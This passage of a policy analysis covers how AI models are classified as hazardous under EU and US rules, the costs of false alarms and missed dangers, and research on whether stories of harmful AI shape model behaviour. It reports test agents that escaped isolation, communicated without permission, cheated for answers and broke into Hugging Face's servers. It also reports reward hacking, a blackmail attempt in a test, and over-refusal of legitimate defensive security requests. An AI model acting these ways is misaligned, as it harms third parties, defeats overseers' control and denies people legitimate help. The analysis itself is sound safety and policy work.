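### Arguing against the classification

When a company notifies the Commission about a model, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company has the burden of proof. Its reasons must be "sufficiently substantiated" and, under the guidelines, must manifestly call into question the presumption of systemic risk.

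The reasons can be forecasts, since the Commission accepts predicted benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, as well as scores the model has already achieved. A company that has not begun training could therefore argue that its planned model will use a great deal of computation and still be less capable than the best models. The Commission would then have to choose between a general presumption and a specific prediction, with no model to test. It can also weigh how far the model will exceed the threshold, so a company whose model will use 1.1 × 10^25 operations has an easier case than one whose model will use 10^26.

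The duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, and they continue unless the Commission accepts the company's argument. If it does, the duties end when the company hears of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A company that never notifies the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model anyway.

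A company cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission reasons that a model with high-impact capabilities poses systemic risks even with a filter, and that the filter belongs in the company's plan for reducing those risks. This reasoning follows the distinction between a hazard and a risk, so Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could not be classified differently merely because one refuses more requests.

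The Act also departs from ordinary ideas of hazard by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. According to the guidelines, the Commission does not regard these capabilities as a fixed level. A model might be able to break into a hospital's network and still fall outside the definition because newer models are far better, even though their existence does not make it any safer. The definition makes more sense as a way of directing scrutiny to models whose dangers nobody has had time to understand.

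### Alerts and intended uses

The Act also provides for models that the computation threshold misses. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

The panel must give reasons for an alert and describe the relevant facts. An alert does not classify a model by itself, but the Commission may respond by demanding information or evaluating the model, and may then designate it as having systemic risk. A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. This process therefore starts with the panel's evidence about a particular model, which the Commission investigates, whereas under the computation rule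 the company has to overcome a presumption against it.

The Act applies a different test to its best-known category, the "high-risk AI system". Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that systems qualify because of their intended use, for example in education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. It compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers could fit to many machines.

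Classifying a system by its intended purpose requires neither a finding that it is dangerous nor a forecast of its capabilities. A simple program that ranks loan applicants can be high-risk, while a much more capable chatbot might not be. The company can determine the class when it decides what the product is for, long before the product works. But intended purpose does not show much about misuse, since a company does not intend criminals to hack with its model. This is one reason for a separate class for general-purpose models.

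The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They also clarified that an AI component of a product counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure could endanger them. The definition excludes components used only for convenience or quality control.

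The amendments did not change how general-purpose models are classified. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the amended text, still gives the threshold as 10^25. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

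### American definitions

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly useful model that exhibits, "or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

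The phrase "could be easily modified" describes the model's present state, even though it sounds like a forecast. It covers what somebody could readily do with the weights as they are, such as cheaply retraining an open-weight model. It would not cover a half-trained model that only months of further training could make dangerous.

The order's reporting rules, however, also covered models that did not yet exist, because they applied to companies that were developing such a model or had shown an intention to. Until officials wrote a technical definition, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The lower threshold was meant to cover small models that might be dangerous because of what they had learned. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

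California's legislature tried to go further in August 2024 with SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some versions that were expensive to fine-tune. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and have a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill therefore required some precautions based on a model's expected size, but developers did not have to judge whether the model was dangerous until it existed and could be assessed.

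California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any solution to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

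In context, that phrase is better read as a demand for evidence before legislating, though by itself it could support classifying models by what they are expected to become. Newsom objected that size was a poor guide to danger. An analysis of the trajectory of AI in general would help lawmakers decide which abilities to worry about and how soon, but it would not show that any particular model had one of those abilities.

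That same month Newsom commissioned a group of academics to study the subject. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, concluded that good policy should use prediction, modelling and historical experience as well as observed harms. They called thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value.

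Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. It applies to developers who have trained a model with that much computation and to those who have started training one and intend to use that much. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send California summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

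The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended Act uses the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

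California and New York have a better term than the EU for the models their laws cover. They call them "frontier" models, which refers to scale, and a model trained with 10^26 operations has that scale whether or not it is dangerous. The EU's term, "with systemic risk", asserts a danger that the Commission has usually only presumed. The state laws can use the weaker term because they mostly require disclosure, and a legislature can reasonably ask a company to explain its precautions without first showing that its model is hazardous.

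### What computation catches early

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the original case for using training computation, or "compute", to identify models that deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability and risk, regulators can express it as a number, companies can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. No test of a model's behaviour has all these advantages, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The paper did not propose compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

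A training-compute threshold gives regulators an early but short warning. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues estimated that developers can typically be sure they will pass the threshold only about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. A regulator would also have the length of the run to arrange experts and equipment. But Erben and colleagues point out that a notice sent before training contains little that would help anyone assess the risks. They would have companies report again when training ends, and once more when the model is final.

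Compute and the loss it predicts are much better guides to general ability than to particular skills. Erben and colleagues report that compute is only weakly correlated with performance averaged over many tasks after post-training, and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. A total above 10^25 might therefore once have been good evidence that a model was among the most advanced, but never that it could break into a network. One of the Act's recitals, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, but a single compute figure is not a strong predictor of systemic risk.

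### Models that the threshold wrongly includes

A fixed threshold covers more outdated models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 operations by about the middle of 2025. They include GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, and Inflection-2, a 2023 model whose developer reported almost exactly 10^25. Both are far behind the most advanced models of 2026, so neither has high-impact capabilities today under the Act's definition. The list also includes three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which may raise concerns about deception but are not obviously useful for hacking.

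The problem will grow as more models pass the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator that meant to scrutinise a few exceptional models would then be supervising a large part of the industry. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that by April it had not committed to doing so. An internal note had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

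Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it identifies roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The higher threshold would have removed GPT-4 and Inflection-2, but also GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both only months old.

The new figure would soon have become outdated too. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

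Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models would have exceeded it, including Gemini 1.0 Ultra from 2023, which was already out of date. A moving threshold keeps the number of models in the class manageable, but one company's model could drop out because another company had trained a bigger one, even though the first model's ability to do harm hadn't changed.

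### Models that the threshold misses

The more serious error is missing dangerous models that fall below the threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the requirement fell to a third each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far too little to trigger the presumption. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but the growing number of outdated models is a reason to raise it, so no single figure can correct both errors.

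OpenAI reported that training its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the chip speed and utilisation the Commission uses in its worked examples, this comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, just over a third of the EU threshold. Yet the version that OpenAI retrained for biology roughly matched o3 on some tests, and Epoch AI believes o3 was above the threshold.

Some of the missing compute is due to how the law counts it. The Commission's guidelines generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But if it distills a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, it need not count the compute used to train the parent, even though the smaller model may get most of its ability from that training. New York's original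 bill dealt with this by covering some distilled models directly.

Fine-tuning by other companies causes a similar gap. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company could remove a model's safeguards or add some dangerous knowledge with a small fraction of that compute.

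*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that none attaches duties to computation at the time of use. Yet a user can often get better results from a reasoning model by paying for it to work longer on a problem. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably fell below the EU compute threshold. An estimate made before training cannot account for how much compute people will later use to run the model, or what software they will build around it.

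Measurement errors matter much less. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations might use 1.04 × 10^25 and cross the threshold unexpectedly. Outsiders' estimates are less accurate. When Epoch AI inferred models' training compute from their benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But even an exact count would leave out the gains from distillation, longer reasoning and better methods.

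*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is fair if the threshold is the only test, but less fair to the EU's version, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold and accept arguments for exempting one above it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, and adds that people differ over which of the two kinds of error they would rather tolerate.

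Testing models directly would avoid many of these errors. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a general measure of capability, much as Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did for their forecasts. Regulators could then identify a small but very capable model and clear a large but mediocre one. But before a model is trained, they would have to forecast its scores, which would be far less certain than estimating its compute.

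A regulator could use compute to decide which developers to watch before training, and tests to decide how to classify the model afterwards. The EU AI Act already permits this, since the Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute threshold. Until the Commission does so, it will learn of a small model with dangerous abilities only if the developer volunteers the information, the scientific panel raises an alert, or its own staff notice.

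## The costs of classifying a model as hazardous too early

A rule that catches dangerous models early will sometimes restrict harmless ones. When that happens, the developer loses money and time, and its customers may lose a useful tool. Critics fear that repeated false alarms would make people ignore warnings, give developers less reason to test, and teach later models to behave badly. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and much of it comes from models that were classified correctly or whose classification remained in doubt.

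### What the safeguards for Astra cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared eleven days after the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. A company that spent $100 million on running monitored models would spend about $20 million more on monitoring them.

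The company also lost time to the two-week pause in training and the longer hold on its largest planned run. In mid-August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure machines. Safety and alignment research moved first, which implies the delays had affected some of that work too.

The suspicion about Astra caused only part of this cost. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened security across its research and expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of the suspicion, OpenAI extended this monitoring to everything else Astra did with tools. OpenAI does not say how much of the cost came from each cause, so the 20% can't be attributed to the classification alone.

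Astra also turned out to be Critical, so these burdens did not come from a false alarm, but they suggest what one would involve. If the September tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have had 25 days of unnecessary extra monitoring and delayed work, though it would have kept the more secure machines. The burden is greater when it remains unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It describes the cost to the company as reasonable but warns that the cost may not be reasonable at higher levels.

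### Legitimate work that safeguards block

Safeguards against hacking also obstruct people who defend computer networks, because attackers and defenders ask about the same software flaws. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

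OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra completed proof-of-concept exploits, small attacks that show whether a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted defenders. The Critical classification explains little of this gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol, classified only as High, completed 5% and 90%. Ordinary users had therefore lost most of this help before Astra. The new drawback was mainly delay, because OpenAI at first limited advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers.

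Even a small rise in wrongful refusals can affect many people. When SecureBio tested the biology safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, while Sol refused 66.2%. But Astra allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, while Sol allowed 99%. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests, Astra would refuse about 167 more harmful ones than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones. That could still be worthwhile if one of those 167 harmful requests would have helped somebody make a weapon.

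*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in an American competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about system hardening (configuring computers to resist attack). When a request contained words such as "exploit", the models refused 50% of the time if the student also claimed to be authorised, and 28.7% of the time otherwise. Real attackers make the same claim, which may explain the higher refusal rate. Verifying users' identities could therefore work better than relying on their own explanations.

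The models in this study dated from 2024, and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal. The results are therefore better evidence that safeguards can misfire than of how often current safeguards misfire. They also do not measure the effect of classifying a model as hazardous, because developers train models to refuse some requests regardless of how the models are classified.

Hugging Face ran into this problem during the July break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

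The safeguards that blocked them were not those of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

### GPT-2 and the credibility of warnings

A warning that seems exaggerated may make people less willing to believe the next one. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

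OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) predicted that people could use systems like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. The company therefore released only a much smaller version of the model. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. This was a version of claim (b), that a model could do harm now, because the full GPT-2 already existed and the forecast was about what people would do with it.

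Many people outside OpenAI were unimpressed. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI* urges the company to release the model and describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses accusations that the company wanted hype.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 345 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it knew of no public release of a full-size model. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible.

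The absence of visible harm is weak evidence that OpenAI was wrong to worry. Suppose someone in February 2019 thought it equally likely that a full release was harmless and that it carried a 25% chance of serious misuse. If the full model was released and no serious misuse followed, the probability that the release had been risky would fall only from 50% to 43%. Some misuse would also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI considered its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text, too inaccurate to use alone, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

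Withholding the model may also have prevented some harm, at least in the first months. But it cannot fully explain why more harm did not occur, because several other groups had working copies by August and other developers released larger language models before November.

The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 provides better evidence against the warning. Anyone could use it from August 2019, and in a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated its text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91). OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. If spammers had lacked only convincing text, some misuse should have appeared within a few months. The last stage of the delay therefore probably achieved little, but that was much harder to know in February.

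Defenders of GPT-2's staged release valued it as practice. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to start creating them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

These reactions show that the warning lost OpenAI some goodwill, but not that it led anybody to dismiss a later warning, which is the effect that would matter most for safety.

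A developer can reduce this risk by publishing its evidence, including results that count against its conclusion. OpenAI did more of this with Astra. The system card describes a browser attack that took 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt to the official release. Staff supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. The card also reports that Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. Readers can use these details to dispute the Critical classification, which would be hard to do with only a general warning about malicious uses.

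### When too many models have the same label

Even if people believe a label, they learn little from it when it covers nearly every model. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. If a regulator labels 12 models and 9 of them are dangerous, a labelled model has a 75% chance of being dangerous. If the regulator labels 90 models to be sure of including all 10, that chance falls to 11%, barely above the 10% chance for a model picked at random. An inspector with time to examine only a dozen models would then get almost no help from the label in choosing them.

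OpenAI treats systems with different biology capabilities as High, so the label alone doesn't show how far apart they are. The company first applied the level to ChatGPT agent in 2025, as a precaution, and it still uses High safeguards for Astra. But Astra was the first model SecureBio had tested that could design plausible new proteins within the limits of the task. It also scored 48% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, where the 80th-percentile score for experts with doctorates was 36%.

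Adding risk levels helps because a more hazardous model can be given a higher one. It also helps to state whether a label is a precaution or a finding. OpenAI did this with Astra, first saying it could not rule out that the model was Critical and later finding that it was. Without that distinction, people who doubt the precautionary labels could come to doubt the findings too.

A precautionary label is also weak evidence for persuading governments or competitors to act, as Anthropic found with biological risk. But the company also blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation, so its experience doesn't show that officials would have acted on clear evidence.

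### Incentives to test and to compete

A label that no test result can change gives a developer less reason to test. Suppose safeguards cost a company $20 million a year, and a thorough round of testing costs $3 million. If the company thinks there is a 30% chance that the tests will clear the model and let it drop the safeguards, testing saves $6 million a year on average, more than the tests cost. If the label would stay whatever the results, testing saves nothing. A developer also has less reason to spend money on making a model safer when the label depends only on what the model's predecessors did.

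The available evidence comes mostly from companies whose labels depended on test results rather than predictions, and those labels seem to have encouraged safety work. Anthropic says its thresholds led it to develop better filters for dangerous biology. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what it would have done without the thresholds.

OpenAI continued testing after it adopted the High label in biology. For the Critical level, it introduced three tests that use unpublished laboratory data, so a model cannot have seen the answers. Astra scored 0.40 on the one that covers how mutations change a protein's function, below the provisional threshold of 0.60. OpenAI also retired an older test after noticing that some checkpoints had inferred from the name of a setting that each question had only one right answer.

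So a precautionary label need not end testing. But OpenAI still had a higher threshold to watch for, and reaching it would require stronger safeguards. We can therefore infer little from its behaviour about what a developer would do if its model were already in the top class and no test result could change that.

Strict rules for one developer can also lead users to switch to another's models. During the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face tried other frontier models before switching to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). In Campbell and colleagues' study, the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of the students' requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, so a defender in a hurry would have had a reason to prefer Llama.

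If enough users switch, restrictions could reduce safety as well as sales, because the developer that monitors its users would see less of what people do with AI. But one emergency and a difference in refusal rates are not enough evidence that a hazard label has shifted the market. Hugging Face also liked GLM-5.2 because the attacker's data and the stolen passwords never left the company's own computers.

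### Whether describing AI as harmful makes it harmful

Some researchers worry that warnings about AI could help bring about the behavior they describe. Language models learn from text that includes safety research and stories about machines turning on people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the hypothesis that this material could shape a model's expectations of how an AI behaves, and that the model might then behave that way.

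In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, to ordinary text, so that these made up about 1% of the total. The AI characters chose harmful actions in one set of documents and good actions in the other.

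The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly giving it the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none about the situations in the other 1,503, so that they could test whether any effect would spread to those situations.

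| Training text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of AI clearly affected the answers, but good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. Adding stories of harmful AI raised the rate by six percentage points in the situations they covered but had no effect elsewhere. Removing text about AI helped more, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so this result does not isolate the effect of warnings.

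The harmful effect also did not always survive post-training. After the team gave every version the same post-training, the model trained on the harmful stories made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. But when they added the stories only near the end of training, some of the increase in bad choices survived post-training. A forum post about the same work, *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their earlier rates of bad choices, so post-training may suppress the tendency without removing it.

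These were small models answering two-choice questions, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the training and see how much the results vary by chance. A model that picks the worse of two written answers might not take the action that answer describes, even if it had the tools.

Related experiments suggest the same. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task. The documents discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it. Depending on the documents, the models then did it either more often or less often. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on stories about admirable AIs, and on documents about the principles the company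 wants Claude to follow, improved behaviour in tests very different from the training material.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in a test, and Anthropic traced this behavior to the science fiction in its training data. Behavior improved with better stories, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since good examples could correct a habit that came from somewhere else.

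AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect is real but doubts that it matters much in practice. It objects that one experiment on reward hacking added the documents by fine-tuning, which affects a model more strongly than the same text would in the middle of pre-training, and that even simple post-training removed most of the tendency. The post-training objection mostly applies to Tice and colleagues as well, but the fine-tuning objection does not, because they mixed their documents into pre-training.

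None of these experiments tested an official label, and there is good reason to expect that one would have a much smaller effect. *Alignment Pretraining* added five billion tokens of harmful stories to pre-training. Its invented documents averaged about 740 tokens, so this was nearly seven million documents. If a regulator's decision led to 1,000 news articles of the same length, the stories would outnumber them by almost 7,000 to one.

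The content would also differ, because a report that a model can break into a hardened browser describes a capability, whereas the stories showed AIs choosing to deceive people or seize power. Unless someone trains the labeled model further, any effect would fall only on later models that learn from the coverage. Developers who worry about that can add examples of well-behaved AI to training data instead of keeping quiet about danger. In the experiments, adding such examples worked much better than removing the discussion of AI.

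## The costs of waiting for proof, and how to weigh the two errors

A company that waits for proof avoids false alarms, but it may learn that a model is dangerous too late to do much about it. How bad that is depends on how long safeguards take to build, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the harm can happen before testers finish, as it did during a test in July 2026.

### Why proof can come too late

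Safeguards take time to build, even in an emergency. After the break-in at Hugging Face that month, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Four weeks after the company disclosed its part in the break-in, many jobs involving its Astra model had still not resumed. A company that waited for proof before it started building safeguards would have to stop for weeks or carry on without them.

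OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision that it has.

Some decisions are also impossible to reverse. A developer can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. Holding a model back is usually easier to undo. For example, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November. But caution can also do lasting damage. Patients may die while a company holds back a medical model that could have saved them, and a hasty law may be hard to repeal.

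The framework covers only dangers whose harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied. It sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No one should wait for a documented case to establish a danger of that kind.

Harm can also come before a developer decides whether to release a model. Under the framework, a model classed as High mainly needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, plus security controls during development. A model classed as Critical needs the full safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This division works if a High model can do severe harm only through the people who use it.

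### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explains that it had made the models less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products, to find out the most the models could do. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment.

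OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many copies of the models, working as agents, got out of the test environment, communicated with one another without permission and searched the internet for the test's answers. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and they later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. No person directed them to do any of this.

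Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from that group. Most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed they would also have to show a proper solution. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents judged the activity unethical and refused to take part.

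Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they tampered with the public models on its platform, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still calls the break-in the most severe activity of this kind the company has identified from its models.

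An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the intrusion, and Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had never intended to release the internal model, so a rule that required safeguards only before release would not have applied to it.

Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects to calling the models "rogue". She thinks people are confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task that OpenAI had directed the models to do. This is a fair point about why the models misbehaved, and it affects how a developer should fix the problem. But the attack still shows that the models could break into a company's servers.

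### How OpenAI had classified the models

OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, not Critical. The internal model's classification is less clear, but it can't have been Critical, because in September OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated at that level.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes outside experts Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who both thought the incident involving the July models appeared to meet the definition of Critical. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the classification and referred to its continuing review.

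The definition of Critical has two conditions, and it is debatable whether the internal model met either. Johnson acknowledged that the first requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones used in July might not qualify. It also requires success against many hardened systems. The second, a new attack strategy carried out from start to finish against a hardened target, seems a closer fit, but it depends on whether Hugging Face was hardened enough. The incident at least made it difficult to rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI deactivated the model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it, but did not classify it as Critical.

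The experts also disagreed with OpenAI about what the High label required. For cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own, in any "large-scale internal deployment". In February 2026, during a dispute over an earlier model, OpenAI argued that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The July agents had worked for days, so Johnson asked where the safeguards were. But it is uncertain whether a test counts as a deployment, so the High label may not have required any of these safeguards while ExploitGym was running.

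### Whether a stricter classification would have helped

When OpenAI came to suspect that Astra was Critical, it isolated the test environments more strongly and monitored Astra's reasoning during tests. If the company had treated the internal model as Critical before testing it, the same steps in June would probably have prevented the break-in or cut it short.

But OpenAI could not have waited for the test results to justify that classification. It was using ExploitGym, among other methods, to find out what its models could do, and a company that adds safeguards only after seeing the results runs the test without them. OpenAI would have had to act on a forecast, or on the doubt that remained before testing. A forecast was available. KQED reports that Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

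OpenAI also had more direct evidence. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating without permission and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. According to Axios, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests. The leaders of the incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

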